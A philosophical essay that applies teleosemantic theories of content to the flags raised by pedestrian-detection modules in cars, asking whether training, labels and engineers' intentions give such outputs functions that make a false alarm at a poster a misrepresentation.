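# What the outputs of engineered perception modules mean, according to teleosemantics

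## Perception modules and the question of what their outputs mean

A perception module is the part of a machine, such as a car, drone or delivery robot, that turns sensor data into reports about the surroundings, such as "pedestrian ahead". Other software in the machine acts on these reports. Teleosemantics is a family of theories in the philosophy of mind about why a state of a brain, or of some other system, is about one thing rather than another. Its proponents look for the answer in the function, or purpose, of the state or of the mechanism that makes or uses it. They developed the theories mainly with animals and people in view. Perception modules raise the same problem in practice, because engineers have to decide when a report is wrong, and a report can be wrong only if it means something definite.

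A car might have a forward-facing camera that feeds a detector, a neural network trained to find people in images. When the detector finds someone, it raises a flag, PED, and attaches a distance in metres. A planner, the software that decides how the car moves, reads the flag and brakes if the distance is short. The planner never receives the image. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) describes cruise-control systems with the same structure. A perception module *h* turns the state of the world *x*, under environmental conditions *e* such as fog or rain, into an observation *y* = *h*(*x*, *e*), and a controller *g* turns *y* into steering, throttle and brake. Any error or omission in *y* is therefore passed on to the controller.

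The US safety standard for automatic emergency braking requires new light vehicles to brake automatically, at any forward speed above 6.2 mph, when a collision with a pedestrian or the vehicle in front is imminent, as AftermarketNews reported in *NHTSA Issues New Standard for Automatic Emergency Braking*. Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that in late November 2026 the road safety regulator proposed moving the compliance deadline from September 2029 to September 2031, and that its administrator said the technology had progressed less than expected.

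### From labelled images to a flag

Engineers collect examples and fit the network to them, rather than programming the detector with a description of what pedestrians look like. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (Braun, Krebs et al., 2018) documents the steps closely. Its detectors are now old, but the basic method is the familiar one.

The team first collected images from a camera behind the windscreen of a car driven through 31 cities in 12 European countries, keeping one frame for every four seconds of driving. Annotators then drew boxes by hand around the people they could see, over 238,200 of them in more than 47,300 images, and a separate team checked the work. The boxes, each with its class, are the labels.

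A network contains a very large number of adjustable numbers, its weights. Given an image, it computes a set of candidate boxes and a confidence score for each. A loss function compares these with the labels and returns a single number, which is larger the more the two disagree. Training lowers that number by small steps:

*w* ← *w* − *η*∇*L*(*w*)

Here *w* stands for the weights, *L* for the loss on a small batch of images, ∇*L* for the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and *η* for the step size. For one of their detectors, Braun and colleagues started with a step size of 0.001, divided it by ten after 100,000 repetitions and again after 250,000, and stopped at 270,000. They then picked the saved version that did best on separate validation images and measured its performance on another set kept for testing.

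Turning the network's scores into PED takes two more steps. First, someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system raises the flag. Lowering the threshold catches more pedestrians but produces more false alarms. Second, the system has to estimate the distance, and with a single camera one simple method is to assume a height for the pedestrian. Braun and colleagues assumed 1.7 metres for everyone when they plotted their results against distance. With a focal length of *f* pixels, a pedestrian whose box is *b* pixels high is then about 1.7*f*/*b* metres away.

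The concept of a pedestrian enters this procedure through the annotators who apply it and the engineers who instruct them. The loss function only compares numbers, and an update moves the weights in any direction that lowers the loss, whether or not the image feature responsible has much to do with being a person.

### The flag in a requirement

A verifier is whoever has to show, by proof or by testing, that the car meets its requirements. One of these will read something like "if a pedestrian is in the path, brake". Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, point out that engineers state safety requirements over objects and their spatial relations, and not over pixels. The planner, however, has no access to objects except through PED. So the verifier has to split the requirement into a claim about the detector and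 a claim about the planner:

- Detector: if a pedestrian is in the path, PED goes up with roughly the right distance.
- Planner: if PED is up and the distance is short, the car brakes.

Together, the planner claim and the detector claim imply the requirement. The planner claim can be checked like any other claim about software, because PED is just a true-or-false variable, and a proof about the planner would still hold if the variable were renamed X17. The detector claim, however, relates the variable to a person in the road. A verifier who also cares about needless braking, which can cause a rear-end collision, will want the converse of the detector claim, that if PED is true, there is a pedestrian.

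The detector claim is hard to state formally. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) describes a "grounding problem". One can stipulate that anything with a head, a torso, arms and legs is a pedestrian, but "leg" is as hard to define over an array of pixels as "pedestrian". *CAMUS* (2019), which proposes using simulators to help specify perception systems, starts from the same problem. To state that a system detected every pedestrian in an image, one must already know whether the image contains any, and the pixels alone do not formally provide that knowledge. *CAMUS* therefore makes the simulator part of the specification, so that a pedestrian is whatever the simulator draws when its settings specify one.

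*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) offers another solution, which is to train a second network to recognise, say, stop signs, and then require the driving network to slow down whenever the second network outputs "yes". This gives the verifier a formula to check, but the meaning of "stop sign" in that formula now depends on another trained network. If that network outputs "yes" for a picture of a stop sign on the back of a lorry, the formula requires the car to slow down for the picture.

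In the pedestrian case, Zheng and colleagues want a perception component to supply its classification along with the evidence for it, an estimate of uncertainty, and the conditions under which the prediction should remain reliable. Otherwise later stages may treat an uncertain prediction as a settled fact. This is sound engineering advice, but it does not settle what the flag means, because a confidence of 0.9 is confidence that something is so, and the number does not specify what.

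### A poster at a bus shelter

Suppose the car comes round a bend, so that for a moment a bus shelter is straight ahead, and on the end wall of the shelter hangs a life-size poster of a woman in a winter coat. PED goes up with a distance of 14 metres and the planner brakes. The shelter is empty. (The distance, as it happens, is about right, since a rule that assumes a height of 1.7 metres works as well on a life-size print as on a person.)

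Two engineers on the team disagree about whether the detector's report, PED, was false. One thinks it was, because she takes PED to mean that there is a pedestrian ahead, and there was none. Her colleague thinks the detector picks out person-like patterns. There was such a pattern on the wall, so he blames whoever connected the brakes to a report of that kind. They agree on every pixel, every score and the force of the braking, but they would repair different parts of the car. She would retrain the detector, while he would put a further check, perhaps a radar, between the detector and the planner.

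Braun and colleagues examined the false alarms of their best pedestrian detector and found that it mainly confused clothes, depictions of people (such as posters) and reflections with real pedestrians. As they raised the threshold, the total number of false alarms fell but the share due to depictions and reflections grew, and some of the detector's most confident mistakes, if they are mistakes, were pictures of people.

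Benchmarks differ over whether to count detections of depicted or reflected people as mistakes. Braun and colleagues gave depictions and reflections a separate label and scored a detection on one as a false positive. They chose this strict policy with the application in mind and noted that a more lenient one would be easy to implement. Zhang, Benenson and Schiele (2017), in *CityPersons*, had annotators mark "fake humans" (posters, statues, mannequins and reflections) in each image as regions to ignore. Detections there do not lower a detector's score. The researchers also kept these regions out of the background examples when training their own detectors, so training did not discourage detections on posters. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, describes annotations that mislabel human figures on posters as distant groups of people, which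 can reward a detector for finding them.

The flag at the bus shelter could therefore be scored as an error, a success, or neither, depending on whose annotations the team used. *Misdetection* is a suitable word for an output that differs from what the engineers count as correct, whether a false alarm or a miss. What counts as a misdetection depends on a scoring rule, which engineers can change for good reasons. But the two engineers at the bus shelter were arguing about whether PED was true that afternoon. Rewriting the evaluation script that evening would not change the answer, unless the script helps determine what PED means.

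### Content and the possibility of error

Philosophers call what a state represents as being the case its *content*. Its *truth condition* is how the world has to be for the state to be true. If the content of PED is that a pedestrian is about 14 metres ahead, its truth condition is that a pedestrian is there, so the flag is false if only an empty shelter is there. A state is a *misrepresentation* if its content is false when the state occurs.

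Whether a state is true thus depends on both the world and the state's content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) illustrates this with the belief that today is sunny. Its truth depends on the weather and on its being about sunshine, since a belief that today is hot might have a different truth value on the same day. A closer look at the bus shelter would therefore not help the two engineers, because they already know what was there but have not agreed on the content to compare it with.

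*Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) notes that a state can represent an object or situation even if the object doesn't exist or the situation doesn't obtain. Many philosophers go further and consider the capacity for misrepresentation essential to genuine representation. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) holds that a theory of content must account for misrepresentation.

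The most obvious theory, that a state represents whatever causes it, fails the test. In the crude version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, a state R represents that an F is present if and only if every occurrence of R is caused by the presence of an F. Suppose Joan sees a small fox at dusk and believes that a cat is present. Cats are then not the only cause of the belief, so on this theory its content cannot be "a cat is present". "A cat or a small fox is present" fits the theory better, but with that content Joan's belief is true and she has made no mistake.

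The same problem arises for PED. Posters also raise the flag, so it would have to mean "pedestrian or poster" rather than "pedestrian". If a mannequin in a shop window raises it the next day, its meaning would have to include mannequins too. Anything that might have counted as an error becomes part of the truth condition, so the flag would never be wrong. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the "or", and credit it to Jerry Fodor. The result would be useless to a verifier, because every detector would be correct whenever it fired, even one that fires at lamp posts.

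Counting only the usual cause of PED would not save the theory, because the content would then depend on the neighbourhood. In a street with more posters than people, PED would mean "poster" and would be false whenever a person triggered it. Better statistics do not help by themselves either. Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that a state may covary with many things at once, including distant objects, the light they reflect and the causes of error, and that the correlations do not show which of these fixes the content. The theory needs a reason to count some causes of PED as the right ones, and the record of what has caused the flag does not provide one.

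### The teleosemantic answer

Teleosemantics explains what a state represents in terms of function. On some versions, a state represents what it has the function of indicating. On others, it represents what must be true for the mechanism that uses it to do its job in the way that explains why the mechanism exists. A state can have a content and be false because a thing can have a function and fail to perform it, as a damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin.

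The main proponents of teleosemantics are Ruth Millikan, David Papineau, Fred Dretske and Karen Neander. *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics* dates the programme to Millikan's work of 1984 and Papineau's of 1984 and 1987. Dretske had initially explained content through information, and added function to his account from 1986. Neander gave an influential definition of biological function in terms of natural selection and later defended a version of teleosemantics centred on information. All four tie content to function, which they usually understand as what a thing was historically selected to do, but they differ over whether content depends more on what causes a state or on how other mechanisms use it.

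In the bus shelter case, the theory favours the engineer who called the report false, provided that the function of PED is to indicate pedestrians or to get the car to brake for them. The verdict depends mostly on that condition. The detector was shaped by a mixture of designers' intentions, annotators' boxes and a loss function, rather than by natural selection, and these influences could imply different functions. The standard theories are about minds and signals, so any verdict about PED is an inference from them.

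When PED goes up and nobody is there, has the module misrepresented the road, or has it correctly represented something less than a pedestrian? The flag may also have no content of its own, and only the thoughts of the engineers who read it do. In that case the flag cannot be false, however badly the car behaves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the question of what makes a state a representation at all from the question of what gives it one content rather than another, and both need answers here.

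The other question concerns verification. Teleosemantic theorists tend to accept that two physically identical creatures can differ in what their states represent, because their histories differ. So two detectors with identical weights might also differ in what PED means. Suppose one team built its detector to protect pedestrians, and another arrived at the same weights by a fluke while building a device to count human figures in street advertising. Detecting the poster at the bus shelter would be an error for the first device and a success for the second, yet both would give the same outputs in every test on the weights and on every drive past the shelter. A verifier who accepts the theory therefore has to look beyond the detector to the data, the labels and the design documents. The verifier also needs to know which of these bear on the content of PED, and what anyone could check once that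 content is known.

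## Proper functions and whether training confers them

A detector's history bears on what PED means only if that history gives the detector a function. The most developed account of how it might do so is Millikan's theory of proper functions. A proper function is what an item should do because of where it came from, whether or not it can do it. The full definition fills two chapters of a book from 1984. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, gives a rough version with two conditions, at least one of which an item A has to meet if it is to have F as a proper function:

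- Direct function: A is a copy, or a copy of a copy, of earlier items that actually did F, in part because of features that A has inherited from them, and A exists because they did F.
- Derived function: an earlier device produced A. That device had F as a proper function, and in its circumstances it would normally get F done by producing something like A.

A heart has the direct function of pumping blood, because earlier hearts pumped blood and so helped to spread the genes that build hearts. A can opener that works on a new principle has no such ancestors, but its inventor made it to open cans. Millikan holds that intentions also have proper functions, which match what the person intends, so the can opener can derive its function from its inventor's intention.

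Both conditions might apply inside a car. The detector is software that somebody copied onto the car's computer. It produced the flag at the bus shelter on one afternoon, and if the flag has a function, it has it because the detector does. Most of the question therefore concerns the detector and the training that shaped its weights.

### Broken items and Normal conditions

Millikan makes function depend on the past so that a thing can have a function it cannot perform. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, and a can opener that cannot open a can is still a can opener. A definition based on what a thing does now, or is disposed to do, has trouble including such cases. Resemblance to working items does not help either, because driftwood can look exactly like an oar without being one, and nobody could list the features that a useless can opener must share with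 useful ones.

The philosopher Robert Cummins proposed instead that a part's function is what it contributes to something the whole system can do. Clouds, for example, function as makers of rain in the water cycle. Millikan accepts this as an account of what it is to function *as* something, but clouds have no purpose, and no cloud is defective for failing to rain. Engineers, however, do call detectors defective. If a file error leaves one copy of the network unable to raise PED, that copy contributes nothing to braking, but a mechanic who finds the fault will still say that the pedestrian detector is broken, not that the car was built without one.

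An item can have a function that it rarely performs. Millikan points out that the typical mating display may fail to attract a mate, yet attracting mates is still its function. Similarly, a detector that missed most pedestrians beyond 80 metres could have the function of finding them at that distance, provided its occasional successes helped explain why engineers kept it.

Normal conditions are the circumstances in which earlier items did the thing that explains why later ones exist. Millikan reaches this definition by ruling out others. A desk lamp gives light when someone presses the switch, but not if it is unplugged or under water. Adding "under normal conditions" would be circular if that meant the conditions in which a lamp works properly. Normal conditions can't be average conditions, because if someone threw every mouse but one into outer space, the average conditions for mice would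 be those of outer space, and we would have to describe the remaining mouse's dispositions accordingly. They can't be the best conditions for survival either, since for a mouse those include the absence of cats. That leaves the conditions in which the dispositions of mice actually helped them survive.

Roloff explains in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* how such conditions enter an explanation. A "Normal explanation" (the capital letter marks Millikan's technical sense) starts with the structure of the item, adds the conditions its predecessors were in when they performed the function, and uses natural laws to show how they performed it. A fuller explanation also covers how those conditions usually arose. For PED, the conditions would presumably include enough light, a clean lens and a view of at least part of the person. They need not be common.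 If no earlier version of the detector ever found anyone in thick fog, thick fog is not a Normal condition for it, even in a city that is usually foggy.

Roloff also distinguishes failure from malfunction. A coffee machine with no coffee in it fails to make coffee, but it is not broken. Similarly, a detector that misses a pedestrian because low sun has blinded the camera has failed without malfunctioning.

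### The case for training as selection

Natural selection is the model for direct functions, and several philosophers argue that learning is similar enough to confer functions too. Applied to a detector, their argument would run as follows:

1. A feature that has persisted because of an effect it had has the function of producing that effect.
2. Training preserves weights that have the right effects and changes those that do not.
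3. So the weights left at the end of training have the function of producing those effects.

*Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) comes close to applying this argument to a detector. Its example is AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that assigns each picture a probability of belonging to each of 1,000 categories. Like the pedestrian detector, AlexNet learns from labelled pictures. After some training, a pattern of activity in the network correlates with pictures of pandas and causes the network to give "panda" a high probability. The weights that connect this pattern to the output tend to persist because the pattern correlates with pandas.

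Butlin mainly asks which systems are agents, and concludes that AlexNet is not one, because its training does not depend on how an output might affect what comes next. But a system can have a function without being an agent, as a heart does. Butlin holds that selection and learning produce functions in the same way, and identifies five elements they share. The right-hand column of the table applies these elements to a pedestrian detector.

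| Shared element | Natural selection | Training a detector |
|---|---|---|
| An entity whose features persist or change | A population and its traits | A network and its weights |
| An environment | The habitat | The collection of labelled images |
| Inputs | The conditions facing a new generation | A batch of images |
| Outputs | What the organisms do | Boxes and scores |
| Feedback | How many offspring they have | The loss and the update it produces |

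Butlin argues that when feedback stabilises a feature, the feature acquires the function of producing whatever effect stabilised it. This account fits training least well for outputs, which Butlin describes as having effects on the environment. During training, the only relevant effect of a detector's bounding boxes is on the loss.

The first premise is too broad. A leak in a gas hose may persist because the gas poisons anyone who comes to repair it, but nobody thinks that poisoning repairers is the leak's function. Butlin follows Shea (2018), who lists the processes that confer functions in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, rather than trying to fix the premise with a general rule. On Shea's account, an output of a system is a "stabilised function" if one of three things has systematically stabilised it: its contribution to evolutionary success, learning from feedback, or, in an organism,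 its contribution to staying alive. A child who learns to clap because it makes a parent smile has acquired a behaviour with the function of making the parent smile, whatever evolution selected for. Shea picks out these processes because they help to explain how organisms reliably produce the same result in varying circumstances, and the leaking hose has no comparable ability.

Shea also allows learning to work through near misses, where an outcome close to the target makes the target more likely next time. This suits detectors, because a box that half covers a pedestrian can get a lower loss than one that covers a tree. Otherwise the account fits detectors less neatly than Butlin's use of it suggests. Shea's stabilised functions are outputs of a whole system. The functions that matter for content, which he calls task functions, are results that the system brings about robustly and that are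 either stabilised or designed. A detector trained on a fixed set of images has never stopped a car, so what training stabilised was its production of boxes that match the labels. The whole car stops short of people, because engineers designed it to. Shea counts design as a source of task functions but sets it aside, because it depends on the designers' intentions and he wants to explain where mental content comes from in the first place.

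Garson and Papineau, in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, give the example closest to how a network works. They imagine a rat in a place where red things are edible and blue things are not. One neuron responds to red and another to blue, and each connects through a synapse to a third neuron that makes the rat eat. Only eating red things brings a reward, so the synapse from the red-responding neuron survives and the other disappears. Garson and Papineau conclude that the surviving synapse has the function of causing feeding and that its activity represents something in the world, though theorists disagree about whether that is food or redness. Neither synapse reproduced, and the rat's evolutionary history need never have involved the red things. On their view, a trait can acquire a function by outlasting its competitors as well as by out-reproducing them.

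### Directed updates and a single network

In evolution, mutations arise at random with respect to what the organism needs, and selection then preserves some and eliminates others. A training algorithm instead calculates which way to change the weights. It also typically revises one network repeatedly, whereas natural selection acts on a population of variants. If functions come from selection, both differences might affect whether training confers them.

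Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider the first difference for language models. They accept that weight changes are directed towards lower loss, but do not think this matters to teleosemantics, because evolution and training are both optimisation processes that give a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. This reply is too quick, because a direct function in Millikan's sense requires more than a goal. The item has to exist because of what earlier items did.

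A simplified detector shows how far training meets that requirement. Suppose that the last step of the network takes a list of feature values *x* for a candidate box and turns them into a score *s* between 0 and 1, using weights *w*:

*s* = 1/(1 + e^(−*w*·*x*))

Let *y* be 1 if the annotators marked a pedestrian there and 0 if they did not. With the loss function that engineers commonly use for yes-or-no questions, the update is then

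*w* ← *w* + *η*(*y* − *s*)*x*

If the score is 0.95 and the label is 1, the factor (*y* − *s*) is 0.05 and the weights hardly move. If the label is 0 instead, the factor is −0.95, so the push on the weights is 19 times as strong and in the opposite direction. Training therefore largely leaves weights alone when they give the right answer, as the second premise requires.

When the answer is wrong, though, the new weights come from a calculation. No earlier network had those exact weights, so nothing they have done can explain why they exist. Updating them is like calculating that a thicker beam will hold and fitting one without trying several. But the calculation starts from the score that the old weights actually gave an image. Training can also run to hundreds of thousands of repetitions, so a pattern of weights that lasts through most of it has been used on a great many images, and its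 outputs on those images are part of the reason it is still there.

The weights therefore fit the task both because training retains what worked and because it calculates corrections to what did not. Randomness matters in biology because, if mutations already tended towards what the organism needed, selection would not fully explain why its traits meet those needs. Selection does not fully explain the fit in training, where changes are directed, so training is a mixture of selection and something more like design. But retention and correction both depend on how well scores match labels, so the directed changes do not make it unclear what the weights are there to do.

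The lack of a population is a harder problem. Garson and Papineau discuss an objection by the philosopher Justine Kingsbury, who imagines a beach where hard rocks erode more slowly than soft ones. The hard rocks persist because they are hard, but hardness is not their function. Garson and Papineau reply that rocks do not form a population in the relevant sense, because how fast one erodes does not affect the others, whereas synapses compete. They add that selection among synapses can be cumulative, with the winners forming new connections, but the sea sorts the rocks only once.

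Weights in a network also compete, in a sense. In the update above, every weight shares the factor (*y* − *s*). Suppose one feature responds to heads and shoulders and another to legs. Once the weight on heads and shoulders is large enough to bring the score close to the label, the shared factor is close to zero and the weight on legs stops growing, even though legs are a good sign of a pedestrian. The growth of one weight has limited the growth of another, which does not happen among rocks. Whether this makes the weights a population is debatable. Roloff thinks the hardest part of treating a learning mechanism as a selection process in its own right is showing that it acts within a definite population.

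Engineers also select in a plainer sense, as when Braun and colleagues picked the best of their saved versions. Those versions competed for a single place and differed in what they did, and the winner was chosen for its performance. This counts as selection even on a strict reading. But it explains little, because the saved versions all come from the same training run and may be very similar. Most of what makes any of them good at finding people was there before the engineers chose.

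### The route through the engineers

Even if training is not selection, the detector could have a derived function. Engineers set up the training procedure to get a network that finds pedestrians, and the procedure does its job by producing such a network. That meets Millikan's second condition, under which the product does not need a selection history of its own. Roloff points out that we then don't need to identify a population in which the product competed.

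Garson and Papineau acknowledge this alternative for synapses. Evolution built the rat's ability to learn from reward, so the resulting synapses could derive their functions from that ability. They find it arbitrary to credit evolution alone, but concede that the issue may not be worth disputing, because the synapses have the same functions either way in all the familiar cases.

Garson and Papineau use addiction as a case in which the two routes to a function diverge. Ordinarily a reward causes the release of dopamine, which strengthens the synapses behind the rewarded behaviour. Some drugs cause the release directly, so the brain strengthens drug-seeking whether or not the drug benefits the animal. They think that the resulting behaviour has the function of getting the drug, and that this function cannot derive from a mechanism that evolved to promote beneficial behaviour. Roloff thinks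 it can, because Millikan's definition lets a product have a derived function as long as the way it came about approximates the Normal one, and dopamine strengthens synapses in these cases much as it always does.

A detector could be in a similar position if a fault in the labels rewarded it for something its engineers did not want. Training would then have stabilised one effect while the engineers intended another. Without such a fault, the two routes may well give the detector the same function, and the objection about populations matters much less. If we rely on the engineers' intentions, however, the detector's function and any content based on it depend on the content of those intentions. That is a serious problem for someone who wants to explain how there can be meaning in a world of physical things, but a small one for a verifier, who can take it for granted that engineers mean something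 by what they write.

### Language models and the selection requirement

Most recent work on teleosemantics and trained networks concerns language models. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask how the lists of numbers inside a language model could be about anything outside it. They argued at first that some models can meet the requirements for this, especially those that developers have fine-tuned on people's judgements of their answers. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, reports that they set two conditions in the version published in 2026. The internal states must carry information about the world through suitable causal connections, and a history of selection must have given them the function of carrying that information.

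Coelho Mollo and Millière think that cameras and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to meet these conditions. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do over a lifetime, and a network trained to predict how such recordings continue. The network's data would be as rich as human experience, but that alone would not connect its states to the things the people had seen. A camera makes the informational condition easy for PED to meet, because light from a pedestrian reaches the sensor and affects the score. But the camera does not by itself give PED a content, because PED must also meet the condition about history.

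*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) argues that language models have more trouble meeting that condition than people have noticed. It concludes that the first stage of training, on large amounts of text, leads a model to represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects it towards human beliefs, as expressed in texts and annotations. One could make the same argument about a detector, because its loss depends on boxes that annotators drew. PED might then mean that an annotator would draw a box here. The argument is less compelling for a detector, since its inputs are images of streets rather than descriptions of them. But it does show that a detector can have a real history of selection and still represent something other than pedestrians.

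### Weights that match by chance

Suppose a random number generator happens to produce exactly the weights of a trained pedestrian detector. A detector using these weights in a car would raise PED whenever the trained one did. Philosophers call this kind of case Swampman, after an imaginary replica of a living person that emerges by accident from a swamp.

Millikan accepts that such a replica has no proper functions. What looks like its heart does not have the function of pumping blood, because it is not a copy of anything and nothing with a function made it. Many people would disagree, but Millikan does not regard invented cases as a fair test of her theory. It is a theory of what functions really are, as chemistry offers a theory of what gold is, and people can be wrong about functions just as they can mistake fool's gold for gold. She also points out that none of the replica's parts could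 be defective, since nothing sets a standard for them. By the same reasoning, the chance detector would make no mistakes at the bus shelter or anywhere else.

Shea reaches a similar verdict but lets the replica acquire functions quickly. In his example, an earthquake assembles a small robot in an engineer's workshop. The robot runs along the bench and always stops at the same place. If a random event changes its wiring so that it stops somewhere else, that is not a failure. But if the first place has a power source and the robot has recharged there a few times, reaching it helps to explain why the robot is still running, and stopping elsewhere now counts as a failure. Shea thinks the consequence is therefore easier to accept on his view than on theories on which a replica would have no content even after a long life of learning.

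A chance detector whose weights no longer change cannot acquire a function by learning, but it could acquire one when engineers test and adopt it. If they see that it picks out pedestrians and install it for that reason, they give it the function of detecting pedestrians, and later copies will exist because earlier ones performed that function.

Some philosophers find the dependence on history so implausible that they have developed versions of teleosemantics without it, although *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* (Hundertmark, 2023) argues against all of them. The case matters little in practice to a verifier, because nobody will find working weights by luck, and Millikan herself treats present abilities as a dependable sign of the right sort of history, much as red litmus paper is a sign of acid. But present abilities are a poor guide to *which* history a module has, as the two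 detectors with identical weights and different purposes showed.

### Copies, compressed versions and second-hand networks

Ordinary copies of a detector are the easiest case for the theory, and arguably fit Millikan's first condition better than training does. Once a detector has passed its tests, the manufacturer copies its weights onto thousands of cars. Each copy inherits its features from a version that found pedestrians, and exists because that version found them. A copy damaged in transit keeps its function, as a malformed heart does.

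Compressing a network changes its weights. Engineers may round them to save memory, delete the ones that contribute little, or train a smaller network to reproduce the larger one's outputs. A rounded network is close enough to the original that one might call it an imperfect copy. The smaller network may have a completely different structure, and here the derived route does better, because the engineers made it to do what the large network does. But if the large network fires at posters and the small one learns to do the same, the small one has matched the large network and may still have failed to find pedestrians. Whether this counts as failure depends on whether its function is only to match the large network or also to detect pedestrians, which is why the engineers wanted the match. Millikan's second condition favours the broader function, since the engineers intended to detect pedestrians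 by means of the smaller network.

Engineers often take a network that has learned to classify all kinds of pictures and continue its training on pedestrians. On Butlin's account, features that survive this training because they help recognize pedestrians acquire a new function, even if they first arose for telling dog breeds apart. Features in layers that the engineers froze have received no new feedback, and they are in the car because the engineers decided to keep them.

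Suppose a car maker buys the device that counts human figures in street advertising and wires it to the brakes without training it further. Shea describes a parallel case in which someone uses a glow worm as a light-sensitive switch that turns on the heating when it gets dark. The worm's light has one function from evolution and another from the person who set up the switch. The advertising counter would likewise keep its function from training and gain a new one from the car's designers. At the bus shelter, its output would correctly indicate a human figure under the old function but wrongly indicate a pedestrian under the new one.

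One could avoid the double verdict by assigning functions by current use, in the spirit of Cummins. This would suit a researcher who wants to know how the parts of a network contribute to the task it performs today, whatever they did during training. But an account based only on current contributions assigns no function to parts that contribute nothing because they are broken, which was Millikan's reason for turning to history. Her theory can accommodate the new use by including the car maker's decision in the history. One output may then have two functions, and someone has to say which matters for the planner.

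### Classes that nobody labelled

Some detectors have no fixed list of classes. Meta's SAM 3, released in November 2025, takes a short noun phrase and outlines every matching object in an image or video. Suppose an engineer types "mobility scooter" into such a detector, and no annotator labelled a mobility scooter in its training data. No past detection of a mobility scooter can then explain why the weights are as they are, so a theory that bases function on history seems unable to explain how the detector could have the function of detecting one.

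Millikan's answer to cases like this is that some functions are relational. A chameleon's skin contains a mechanism that rearranges its pigments. Assuming that the purpose is camouflage, the mechanism's function is to make the skin match whatever the chameleon is sitting on, rather than to produce any particular colour. When the chameleon sits on something green, the mechanism acquires what Millikan calls an adapted function, to make the skin green. The green surface is the "adaptor". The resulting colour has the derived function of hiding the animal, even if no chameleon has ever been that shade before.

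Roloff's second example is the dance with which a honeybee directs other bees to nectar. The bee's dance mechanism has the function of producing a dance that stands in a certain relation to the nectar's location, and thereby getting other bees to fly there. When the nectar is to the southeast, the dance has the derived function of sending them southeast, even if no bee has ever performed that exact dance before. Roloff insists that an adapted function is just a relational function described together with the item's current situation, and so adds nothing to the original theory.

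Even an ordinary pedestrian detector needs derived functions, because its reports vary with where the pedestrian is, and "14.2 metres" may never have come up in training. In that respect it resembles the bee's dance, which can indicate any number of places but always concerns nectar. Garson has argued that derived functions cannot explain much beyond such recombination, and certainly not ideas like communism. Roloff replies that this limit applies to the bee's dance but not to relational functions in general. A mechanism for forming concepts might have the function of producing a concept of whatever the person has just come across, in which case almost anything could be the adaptor.

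A detector that takes text prompts has this open slot in place of a fixed class. If training preserved its weights because they marked what the accompanying phrases named, it has the relational function of marking whatever the phrase names. When the prompt is "mobility scooter", that prompt is the adaptor, and the detector has the adapted function of marking mobility scooters. The outline it draws has whatever further function the system gives such outlines, for instance to make the planner slow down. If the detector outlines a pushchair, the output can be false even though nobody ever labelled a mobility scooter.

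This depends on which relation the training established. The same history might fit a narrower relation, such as marking what the phrase names only if it is a common kind of object. Evidence from before the release can help here. If the engineers tested the detector on classes kept out of the training data, and released it because it did well on them, then success with unlabelled classes is part of why the copies in use exist, and the narrower relation would leave that out.

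Normal conditions also limit what a prompt can do. In the Normal explanation of the detector's successes, something in training connected the words of the phrase with the look of the thing, perhaps by way of related words. A brand name invented last week has no such connection, so whatever the detector outlines is a guess. According to Roloff, a product can have a derived function even if it came about in a way that only approximates the Normal explanation, but Millikan did not define how close the approximation must be. She accepts that derived functions have borderline cases, which arise when the producer has partly failed. An outline drawn in response to an unknown brand name may be one of them, in which case the theory does not settle whether the outline is false or has no content.

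## When the objective, the labels and the designers disagree

An engineered detector, unlike an evolved one, can fall short of a written aim. It has a loss function, a set of labels, a team that decided to release it and a document that states its purpose. Each helps explain why the detector in the car has the weights it has. They usually agree, because engineers work to align them. When they don't, anyone who derives content from function has to choose between them or explain why no choice is needed.

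### Four selectors

- The loss function acts on the weights during training and favours outputs that lower the average penalty.
- The labels, which annotators usually draw by following a written guide, determine which outputs the loss function penalises.
- The release decision picks one trained version over its rivals. The copies in cars exist because of it.
- The stated purpose is what the designers wrote down, for instance that the detector should find every person the car might hit. It is the reason the team trained a network at all.

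The loss and the labels are easy to confuse, but they can favour different outputs. Take a group of images that the network cannot tell apart, and let *q* be the share of them in which annotators marked a pedestrian. Let *c* be how many times more heavily the loss function penalises a miss than a false alarm. The average loss for a score *s* is then

*L*(*s*) = −*cq* ln *s* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *s*)

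which is lowest when

*s* = *cq*/(*cq* + 1 − *q*)

With *c* = 1, the best score is *q*. With *c* = 9 and *q* = 0.1, it is 0.5. Suppose the system raises PED at 0.5, and the images show dark shapes at the roadside, mostly bin bags. It will raise PED for all of them. According to the labels, nine out of ten of these will be false alarms, although training did what the engineers set it up to do.

PED means that there is a pedestrian, even though reading it as "there is at least a one-in-ten chance of a pedestrian" would make all those flags true. The engineers set *c* to 9 because hitting a person is worse than braking for a bin bag. That is a reason to tolerate some false reports of people, and it makes sense only if the reports are about people. Millikan's theory allows this, since an item can have a function that it rarely performs.

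### Gaps in the guide and gaps in the boxes

Suppose the designers want the car to protect everyone in the road, but the team reuses an annotation guide written for people on foot. Following the guide, annotators leave electric scooter riders unmarked, so the network learns to give such riders low scores. A scooter rider then crosses in front of the car, PED stays down and the car does not brake. If a lowered PED flag means that nobody is ahead, was it false in this case?

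Annotation guides do draw distinctions of this kind. *CityPersons*, for instance, classes people on bicycles and motorbikes as riders, separately from pedestrians. Such a distinction becomes a problem only when someone trains a detector on one of the classes and expects it to protect people in both.

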